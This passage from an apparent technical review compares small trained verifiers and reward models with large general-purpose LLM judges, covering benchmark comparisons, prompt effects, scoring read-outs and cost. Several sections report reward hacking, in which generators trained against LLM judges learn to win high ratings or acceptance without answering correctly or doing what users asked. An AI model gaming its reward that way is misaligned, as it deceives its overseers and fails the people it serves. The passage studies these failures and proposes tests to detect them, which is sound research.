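| Maimon and colleagues | CWM and Qwen2.5-7B | CWM, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B | New generators, with the domain fixed | Families missing from training; tasks without public tests |
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentV-RL) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same model for maths, Qwen3-8B for code and factual questions | New maths questions; then generator, domain and tools together | A new generator in maths; generators outside the Qwen family |
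| Xu and colleagues (FARE) | 12 generators, plus existing datasets | Many models | Several benchmarks, domains and judging tasks | A family deliberately kept out of training |

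## Comparing a small trained verifier with a much larger general-purpose model

A small judge can improve a lot with training and still perform worse than a larger model with a good prompt. Some published comparisons favour the trained judge and others favour the larger model. Much of the disagreement comes from which benchmark the researchers chose and how they ran the larger model.

### Small judges outside their own test sets

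Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four open judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus), most of which have 7 or 13 billion parameters. On their own test sets, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J each came within 2 to 7 points of GPT-4, and Prometheus beat it.

The judges did much worse on other material. On MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. In the adversarial parts of LLMBar, the wrong answer is more fluent or longer than the right one. None of the four judges scored above 46.8% on any of these parts, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

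Part of the loss came from the test format. Prometheus was trained to grade single answers, and when asked to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test set, it was right 24.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades. This closed about half of the gap with JudgeLM, which scored 82.4%.

Huang and colleagues also trained three judges on JudgeLM's data. One that wrote its judgments as text scored 82.4%, the same model trained as a classifier scored 82.2%, and a classifier built from DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that doesn't generate text, scored 81.3%. Writing the judgment out added almost nothing, which supports the researchers' view that such judges work as classifiers for one task. But all of these judges learned by imitation from 2023 data, so the result may not hold for judges trained with reinforcement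 learning.

In a newer comparison, Qian and colleagues tested eight trained judges with 3 to 70 billion parameters alongside four general-purpose models. One of the general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained to reason at length, beat all eight judges on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Three judges beat it on RewardBench, each by less than a point.

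In the same results, CompassJudger2-7B beat the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size, on three of the four benchmarks. Qian and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter judge beat DeepSeek-R1-70B on all four, scoring 74.5% against 67.1% on JudgeBench. However, the comparison included no closed commercial models.

### The best results for small judges

Skywork's two fine-tuned judges are the clearest success on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues tested them and the Llama 3.1 models they were built from, with the Llama models using a prompt that asks for the judge's own answer first. The figures are consistent accuracy:

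| Subject | Llama 8B | Skywork's 8B judge | Llama 70B | Skywork's 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 38.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Reasoning | 45.9 | 54.1 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| Maths | 44.6 | 73.2 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Coding | 33.3 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Overall | 40.9 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |

Training added 12.6 points to the 8B model and 5.1 to the 70B model, and the trained 8B judge did about as well as the untrained 70B model. The gains were largest in maths, and coding did not improve. The 8B judge's verdicts were also inconsistent less often when the order of the answers was swapped. Based on the earlier estimates for the two 8B models, the gain in single-order accuracy was roughly 2 to 7 points.

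The best evidence for small judges on RewardBench 2 comes from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. In Malik and colleagues' table, it leads Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model, by 4.6 points overall, despite trailing it by 12 points in Math. But much of this lead comes from the Focus domain, where Skywork is 17.9 points ahead. Without Focus, its overall lead shrinks to 2.0 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

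Reasoning also seems to matter little in the Focus domain. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 96.0 on it, above every general-purpose model in the table, but only 69.4 in Math.

Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs a number, so its success doesn't show that small generative verifiers can also succeed. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter generative judges on five of the benchmark's six domains, leaving out Ties. The judges averaged between 43 and 47, while an ordinary Qwen3-8B with a plain prompt averaged 57.

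### The same base model, on the same items

A trained judge may score well simply because it started from a good model. Running the base model with a prompt separates the two, and Qian and colleagues did this for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B with a prompt | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with a prompt | 88.2 | 74.5 |
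| Qwen3-32B after training | 92.2 | 89.2 |

The trained 14B model beats the untrained 32B one on both benchmarks, so in this case training helped more than doubling the model's size. The 15-point gain on RM-Bench calls for some caution, though, because base models' scores vary a lot between papers. Qwen3-8B scored 67.6 on RM-Bench in *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) and 79.9 in the paper that introduced FARE. If a different set-up can change an untrained model's score by 12 points, a weak set-up for the base model could account for much of an apparent training gain.

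The choice of test items can also put the base model at a disadvantage. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers that compare an answer with a reference solution, and built a benchmark, VerifierBench, to test them. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier was right 87.5% of the time, against 57.9% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. But they had removed every item on which the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 agreed, so at least one of these models had misjudged each remaining item. On the hard part of VerifyBench, another team's benchmark, the verifier scored 88.1% and the base model 65.4%, a smaller but still large gap.

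Copying another model's score from a different paper is risky because papers may use the same benchmark in different formats. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the Math and Safety domains of RewardBench 2 and splits each question into three pairs, which raises the expected score from guessing from 25% to 50%. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 87.6 on RewardBench 2 in the benchmark's usual format and 95.0 in pairs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* similarly warns that its pairwise RM-Bench scores are not directly comparable with those of reward models that output a number.

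### The best prompt for each side

Yue and colleagues show how much a prompt can matter. They had a strong model study a judge's attempts at 100 labelled cases from each domain and write several alternative judging procedures. They kept the procedures that worked best on those cases, added more specific principles, and tested the resulting prompt on the remaining cases, all without changing any model's weights.

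| Judge | Plain prompt | Developed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 70.5 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B, a trained judge | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 86.8 |

These are averages over the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties. The 8B reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 84.7 on the same domains in Malik and colleagues' table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would therefore trail it by 16 points with a plain prompt and lead it by 2 with a developed one. The two sets of items differ slightly, so the 2-point lead means little, but the developed prompt clearly closed most or all of the gap.

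DeepSeek's scores rose most in instruction following (from 45.0 to 76.1) and Safety (from 68.0 to 96.4). Safety probably improved because the plain prompt did not explain when the benchmark counts a refusal as the better answer. A reward model can learn such conventions from its training data, while a general-purpose model needs them stated in the prompt. If so, a small trained model's apparently superior judgment is partly knowledge of the labelling rules. However, the developed prompt also drew on labelled cases from the benchmark, so it is closer to a small amount of training than to an ordinary prompt.

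The trained judge also benefited from prompt development, so developing a prompt only for the large model would also be unfair. In this experiment, DeepSeek's lead over Rubric-ARM-8B grew from about 6 to 11 points when both used developed prompts.

Adding instructions does not always improve a model's score. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.0 to 50.6 when it first wrote its own criteria for each question. A prompt developed for Focus lowered accuracy on Factuality by 21 points. Testers therefore need to try several prompts for both the verifier and the larger model, using separate development items and about the same number of attempts for each.

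Many papers put less effort into the general-purpose models. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gives them all the same standard prompt, while each fine-tuned generative judge uses the template it was trained with. This makes the general-purpose models comparable with one another, but it probably favours the trained judges.

### Equal samples and reasoning effort

Many recent models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and the setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench at three levels:

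| Subject | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 69.4 | 86.7 | 89.8 |
| Maths | 83.9 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 83.3 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 70.6 | 76.6 | 80.9 |

A trained judge that scored 75% would score above o3-mini at low reasoning effort but below it at high effort. Extra reasoning helped most with logic puzzles and code, where a model can work through the problem step by step. It helped less with knowledge questions, presumably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

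On VerifierBench, the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. Every model had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning, which suits a verifier trained to answer that way. The test is fair for a developer who needs very fast verdicts, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would still lose if it could check the answer step by step.

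The number of samples should match as well. If a small verifier averages 32 judgments of each answer, the large model should get 32 too, or the paper should report what each side's judgments cost. Token limits are easier to equalise. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, gives each of its three judges 8,192 tokens so that those that reason at length can finish. Identical settings are not always possible. In that study, two judges ran at temperature 0, but GPT-5.5 doesn't accept a temperature setting, so it used its default.

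### A change of prompt

A judge that works only with its training prompt can do well on a benchmark and still be hard to use. Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, but both still produced their usual output format. When the prompt included a few worked examples, JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test set fell from 82.4% to 68.6%.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by training CompassVerifier on many rewritten versions of its prompts. They tested it on VerifyBench twice, once with their own prompt and once with the benchmark's. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points for all three model sizes and stayed above 86%. Two rival families of verifiers, xVerify and one from Tencent, scored between 77.9% and 83.2% with their own prompts. With VerifyBench's prompt, they failed to follow the instructions at all and received no score.

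CompassVerifier's F1 score, which gives more weight to how well a verifier identifies correct answers, fell further, from 81.1 to 74.3 for the largest version. General-purpose models also lost accuracy with the benchmark's prompt, with Qwen2.5-72B losing about 15 points and DeepSeek-V3 losing 3. So sensitivity to the prompt varies by model and is not limited to small trained ones, although only the trained rivals failed completely.

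All of these verifiers had a reference answer, so the result shows that CompassVerifier can match answers to a reference under an unfamiliar prompt, but not that it can check an answer when nobody knows the solution.

### How the score is read out

General-purpose judges usually write a whole number, such as 4 out of 5. This hides differences between answers that the model rates almost equally. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to all the possible scores:

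$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $v_g$ is one of the $G$ possible scores, $p(v_g)$ is the probability that the model writes it, and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose a model gives one solution a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, for an average of 4.6. It gives another solution a 55% chance of a 5, 25% of a 4 and 20% of a 3, for an average of 4.35. The most likely score is 5 in both cases, so an ordinary judge would rate the two solutions equally.

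In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One attempt compared the new query's output with the original's. The other never checked the new query on the real database, and it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the two attempts 100 times:

| Scoring method | Prefers the correct attempt | Tie | Prefers the wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
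| Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over the same 5 scores | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 scores | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because breaking ties at random would already give the whole-number judge about 56 correct choices. Still, changing the arithmetic clearly made the same model more useful.

Changing how a judge's scores are obtained can reverse the ranking of a trained model and a general-purpose one. RoboRewardBench tests whether a judge can tell which of two robot videos shows more progress on a task. RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, was right on 81.4% of 500 pairs. Qwen 3.6 35B, which had no such training, was right on 70.8% with whole-number scores and 87.4% with averaged scores and eight repeated judgments.

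This comparison isn't quite fair to the trained model, because only the larger model used the averaged read-out. In a separate test, Kwok and colleagues gave RoboReward-8B the same averaged read-out and eight repetitions, and its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. These changes might have improved its results on the video pairs as well.

The averaged read-out requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for such models. Another option is to sample many whole-number judgments and average them, but this takes more computation. On runs from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, averaging 16 whole-number judgments was only about as accurate as one judgment with the averaged read-out.

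### Who supplied the labels

Developers often train a small judge on verdicts from the same large model they later compare it with. The comparison is then hard to interpret, especially if the large model also labelled the test set. Huang and colleagues' results illustrate the problem:

| Test set | Who labelled it | Measure | The judge made for it | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.2% |
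| PandaLM | People | Accuracy | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J | People | Agreement | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | Correlation | 0.864 | 0.742 |

GPT-4 scored highest on both human-labelled sets. Prometheus was the only trained judge to beat it, and GPT-4 had written the questions, answers and labels in both Prometheus's training data and that test. Prometheus reproduced those labels better than the version of GPT-4 in the comparison did. This shows that Prometheus imitates one labelling run well, but it doesn't show that Prometheus judges answers better than GPT-4.

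Even strong judges disagree enough that the choice of labeller matters. In *ComplexIF*, three judges scored the same saved answers from 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 68.1%, and GPT-5.5 gave 61.2%. A small judge trained on Claude's verdicts would probably score higher on a test labelled by Claude than on one labelled by GPT-5.5.

A verifier can outperform the model that supplied its training labels when the test labels are independent of that model. According to Liu and colleagues, xVerify was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.8% on VerifierBench, where people had labelled the disputed items, while GPT-4o scored 76.4%. However, GPT-4o again had to answer without reasoning.

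Qian and colleagues compared their small judge with its teacher, a panel of larger models with 260 billion parameters in total. The judge learned from the panel's written discussions, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched a human vote. On RewardBench, the panel scored 94.5% and the small judge 91.3%. More papers could include this comparison, which shows developers how much accuracy they lose by using the smaller model.

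Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3 in the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, even though it was one of the two models that had to agree on every label in that domain. When labelling, it judged whether a single answer was accurate, which may be easier than finding the accurate answer among four.

### Cost per judgment

A small judge need not be cheap to run. As a rough guide, the computation for a judgment grows with

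$$\text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens written} \times \text{samples}$$

By this measure, an 8-billion-parameter verifier that averages 32 judgments uses as much computation as a single judgment of the same length by a 256-billion-parameter model. The first term counts only the parameters that work on each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, that is a small part of the total. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time. (Its 235-billion-parameter opponent was also a generative reward model, so that comparison doesn't set a small judge against a general-purpose one.)

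Output length can affect a judge's running time more than model size does. Qian and colleagues' judge, which writes out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators before giving its verdict, took 1.5 minutes to make 100 judgments. A 32-billion-parameter judge with ordinary reasoning took 1.0 minute, and the panel that Qian and colleagues' judge learned from took 2.9 minutes.

The total cost also depends on how many judgments a task needs. To choose the best of 16 answers, a pointwise verifier makes 16 judgments, and a pairwise judge that compares every pair makes 120. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of pairwise comparisons by first comparing each answer with two others, then comparing all of them with a few leading candidates. With two leading candidates, this takes 45 comparisons.

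Training a small verifier adds to its cost. Qian and colleagues' main training took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors. The expense is easy to justify for reinforcement learning, which can need millions of judgments, but a developer who needs only a few thousand might spend less by paying for a large model.

A small judge can also be combined with a larger model. Huang and colleagues accepted the small judge's verdict when it assigned that verdict a high probability, and sent the other cases to GPT-4. They report about the same accuracy as GPT-4 alone, for half the fees.

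### A current version of the large model

Many papers still compare their judges with models from 2024. *RightDiff* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, both from November 2026, use GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B as prompted judges. These baselines are useful for comparison with older papers, but they can't show how a new judge compares with the models a developer would use today.

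*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 prompted judges and shows how far the field has moved. It measures agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If both verdicts are equally common, a kappa of $\kappa$ corresponds to an accuracy of $(1+\kappa)/2$, which gives the approximate percentages in brackets:

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
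|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 (94%) | 0.879 (94%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 (92%) | 0.898 (95%) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.687 (84%) | 0.880 (94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 (80%) | 0.879 (94%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.309 (65%) | 0.745 (87%) |

GPT-4o came 18th of 21 on both benchmarks, so a judge that beats it may still be worse than most alternatives. The newer models have nearly equal scores on RewardBench but very different scores on JudgeBench, which has harder questions.

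Skywork-Reward-V2 fits the same pattern. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, the 8B model scored 97.6% on RewardBench, above all of these general-purpose models, though overlap with training data may have helped it. On JudgeBench it scored 76.4%, well ahead of Qwen3-32B at 61.5% but roughly 16 to 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The two papers used different prompts and selections of items, which could shift the gap by a few points but probably not close it. These results and Gemini's lead in the Math domain of RewardBench 2 suggest that small trained models can match large ones at recognising the kind of answer labelled as better in a benchmark, but not yet at checking difficult work.

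There seem to be no published JudgeBench or RewardBench 2 scores for the leading general-purpose models released since *Reliability without Validity* appeared in June 2026. RewardBench 2 also lacks scores for the leading models of mid-2026. Its most recent results cover DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B, neither of which was among the strongest models. Any claim that a small judge beats the best models of late 2026 on these benchmarks therefore requires running those models on them.

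A developer who can afford to train a judge can usually afford to test it against a current general-purpose model. *OSReward* ran 27 judges with the same prompt as its own trained models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and, at several levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.5. JudgeBench needs only 700 judgments to cover its main set with each pair of responses shown in both orders.

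## Checking whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

A verifier's benchmark score is a much better predictor of how well it chooses among finished answers than of how well it supplies rewards while a generator trains.

Best-of-N limits the harm a verifier's errors can do because it doesn't change the generator. Picking the best of N answers makes any one answer at most N times as likely as before. Suppose a generator makes a certain kind of mistake once in 1,000 answers, and the verifier always gives that mistake the highest score. With 16 answers per question, best-of-N selects the mistake on about 1.6% of questions.

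Training a generator against a verifier can make a rare mistake common if the verifier accepts it. Each time the mistake appears, it earns a high reward, and the next update makes it more likely. If the verifier accepts the mistake every time but accepts correct answers only 90% of the time, a generator that fully maximises its reward will eventually make the mistake on every question. A test on the generator's original answers would barely have shown the problem, because few of them contained the mistake. Training is therefore a harder test of transfer, because the generator's answers keep shifting towards whatever the verifier accepts.

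### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts Best-of-N results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained by imitation, generated 16 answers to each question from seven tests of maths, programming, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with their average scores on the seven tests at 0.87. Of RewardBench 2's six domains, Factuality was the best predictor overall, and Math predicted the maths and programming results particularly well.

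A single generator wrote all the candidates. The researchers also tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of their 16 answers were right for the choice among them to matter much. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a generator with many wrong answers for the verifier to reject. It may be lower for strong generators, for which the gain from a verifier is usually small.

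The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. Malik and colleagues published both the RewardBench 2 score and the Best-of-N result for the 17 reward models that they later used in training. The correlation is 0.92 across all 17, but it falls to 0.66 without the three trained on reversed labels. A developer choosing among reasonably good verifiers should expect a correlation closer to 0.66.

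### The same reward models in training

Malik and colleagues then used each of the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the generator:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
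| From the Tulu line, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| From the Tulu line, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first group, a better benchmark score made no difference. The reward models were up to 19 points apart on RewardBench 2, but the generators trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. The very bad reward models did score poorly on the benchmark, and they led to clearly worse results.

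The Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in Best-of-N, yet they were among the least useful in training. The one that scored 72.9 raised the generator's average by only 0.4 points, to 54.5, while a Tulu-based one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Training data doesn't explain the gap. Reward models trained only on Tulu's preference data raised the generator's average to between 59.5 and 60.7 if they came from the Tulu line, but only to 56.4 if they came from Llama Instruct. The same gap appeared in a second set of runs with a different training setting.

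The two lines are closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the same Llama base model. The researchers used only reward models with the generator's tokenizer, so the experiment did not test a more distant family, such as a Qwen reward model training a Llama generator.

All 17 reward models output a number, so generative verifiers might behave differently. The results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps could get worse results.

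### A negative correlation among the top models of 2024

Frick and colleagues had already found that RewardBench could mislead developers. They used each of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer each reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and another, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers trained the nine copies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, then put them on Chatbot Arena for users to compare.

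The users cast 12,190 votes. Among these top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce copies that users rated lower. The copy trained with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, had an Arena score of 1173, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama. The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216. Its 38-point lead over the untrained Llama means it would win about 55% of votes between the two.

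The result shows that differences near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard were no guide to usefulness. It doesn't mean that a bad score is a good sign. The result covers nine models that the researchers had selected for their high scores, and a correlation in such a narrow range can easily change with a few more models.

Preference Proxy Evaluations did better, with a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and the users' ratings. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark also had an advantage because its human votes came from Chatbot Arena too. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a model trained against it can exploit any weak area. This is a reason for developers to check a verifier's worst domain as well as its overall score.

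This form of training also leaves less room than reinforcement learning for exploiting the reward models' errors. The untrained Llama wrote all the answers in advance, so the copies could not generate new answers during training that the reward models would overrate.

In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the Llama-based reward models also scored at least as well as the matching Tulu-based ones on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, so using one of these benchmarks instead would not have solved the problem. None of them accounts for which generator the reward model will train.

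### Judges that agreed with their teacher

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with trained judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rated answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models to give the same ratings. Some judges output only a rating, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before reinforcement learning.

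The judges then supplied the reward for three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b rated the generators' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rating only | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
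| 14B, rating only, with written criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on held-out answers did not predict what happened in training. The third and fourth judges had nearly identical agreement but opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement in the table was one of those that failed. With every judge, the generators eventually earned close to the maximum reward, so the reward did not reveal the failures either.

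The high ratings in the last two rows make judges that reason look more successful than they were. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from a Llama generator trained with the 4B judge and found that the generator had learned a consistent way to get high ratings from gpt-oss-120b without doing what users had asked. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions, including adding rules aimed at this behaviour, did not stop it.

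The answers also scored well with GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training and is a judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to user requests. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama generator's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5. The generators built from Qwen models did not do as well there, but the Llama result alone shows that a second language model can't serve as the only independent check on the first.

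The same concern applies to one of the better results for a small generative verifier. *CE-RM* used its 4-billion-parameter model as the reward for training Qwen3-8B and compared it with CompassJudger1-32B, which is eight times larger. The smaller model had scored higher on RewardBench 2 (74.6 against 56.5), and it also produced larger gains in training. With eight answers per prompt, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 9.8 to 18.2 with the smaller model and to 13.6 with the larger one. Its creative writing score rose from 14.4 to 49.1 and 39.4, respectively.

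Here the benchmark and the training results agree, but a language model scored the outcome. Nothing suggests that Qwen3-8B learned to write answers that get higher scores than they deserve, but the scores alone can't rule that out, and the largest gain was in creative writing, where the Llama generator had also done best. The reward model and the generator are both from the Qwen3 family, so the result doesn't show how CE-RM would work with another company's generator.

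### More approval without more correct answers

Maths problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the grade-school problems of GSM8K to train two small Qwen2.5 generators. The reward came from general-purpose models that saw each problem and solution but not the true answer, and gave a verdict without reasoning. The table shows results on 200 held-out problems for some of the 12 combinations of generator and judge, along with control runs that rewarded the true answer:

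| Generator | Source of the reward | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |
| 0.5B | True answers | – | 33% to 32% |
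| 1.5B | True answers | – | 61% to 65% |

In the first row, the judge accepted far more answers by the end, but accuracy did not detectably rise at any point. None of the 12 combinations gained more than 4 points on average, even at its best checkpoint. The generators had learned to write answers that looked right to the judge.

In the control runs, rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5B generator's accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were at least partly responsible for its lack of progress when they provided the reward. The 0.5B generator gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Its flat accuracy in the first row may be due to the short training recipe as much as to the judge, although the judge's approval still rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

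Wang measures the damage by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, adjusted for the share it accepted at the start:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

Here $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start, and $F$ is the share it accepted later. In the first row, the share rose from 27% to 86%, so $h$ is about 0.81. If the judge accepted every wrong answer, $h$ would be 1.

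Testing judges before training helped somewhat to predict $h$. Judges that better separated the generator's correct answers from its wrong ones before training usually ended with a lower $h$ (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But judges with similar AUROCs before training could end with very different values of $h$. With the 0.5B generator, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families started with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83, and finished with $h$ at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

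The generators had also moved much further than Best-of-N can move them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much a generator's distribution of answers has changed. For Best-of-N it is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 2.5 for 32. In two of Wang's combinations, it had reached between 5 and 16 by the time $h$ passed 0.3. Frick and colleagues chose 32 answers per question partly because they expected a shift similar to that of PPO. That may hold for training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Wang used no such penalty.

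Larger and trained verifiers may resist this kind of training better than Wang's judges did. The study used one task and generators of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so its figures don't show how large the problem is elsewhere.

### First test: best-of-N on the intended generator

A developer can check a verifier in two stages, starting with the one that needs fewer resources. The first stage needs a few hundred new questions with known answers, at a difficulty where the generator is right only some of the time. The answers should come from the generator the developer plans to use, because the choice of generator can change which verifier is better. In Frick and colleagues' results, the reward model InternLM2-7B had a higher AUROC than OffsetBias-8B on Llama 3 8B's answers (0.66 against 0.58), but a lower one on Claude 3 Haiku's (0.57 against 0.65). Differences between the two question sets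 could explain part of that reversal.

The generator writes 32 answers to each question, and the verifier scores them all. The tester then calculates how often the verifier's choice is right when it chooses from 1 answer, 2 answers and so on up to 32. This doesn't require repeated sampling. If the $n$ answers to a question are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, without ties, the expected accuracy with $K$ of them is

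$$A_K = \sum_{i=1}^{n-K+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{K-1}}{\binom{n}{K}}\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if the answer in position $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose there are four answers, and only the second and third in the ranking are correct. The verifier's choice is right 50% of the time with one or two answers, 25% with three and never with four, because the full set always includes the wrong answer that it ranks first.

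A curve that rises and then falls suggests that some of the verifier's highest scores go to wrong answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations found such curves for several reward models. For InternLM2-7B on Claude 3 Haiku's answers, the average over five tests was 0.57 at the best point on each curve but 0.46 with all 32 answers. Such a verifier is a poor choice for training a generator, because training will push the generator towards the answers the verifier scores highest.

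The curve needs a few comparisons to be informative. Choosing answers at random gives the generator's own accuracy, and choosing a correct answer whenever there is one gives the highest accuracy any verifier could achieve. Majority voting is an alternative that takes little extra compute when answers can be compared directly. Comparing the verifier with its base model before verifier training, and with a current general-purpose model, shows whether the special training was worthwhile, provided both models have good prompts. This test is enough for a developer who only wants to choose among finished answers.

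### Second test: a short training run with an independent measure

If the verifier will supply rewards, the next stage is to train the intended generator with it briefly. At regular intervals, the generator answers a fixed set of held-out questions, and the tester records the share of answers that the verifier accepts and the share that are correct. If both rise together, the verifier is helping. If acceptance rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the generator is learning to get its answers accepted without getting more of them right.

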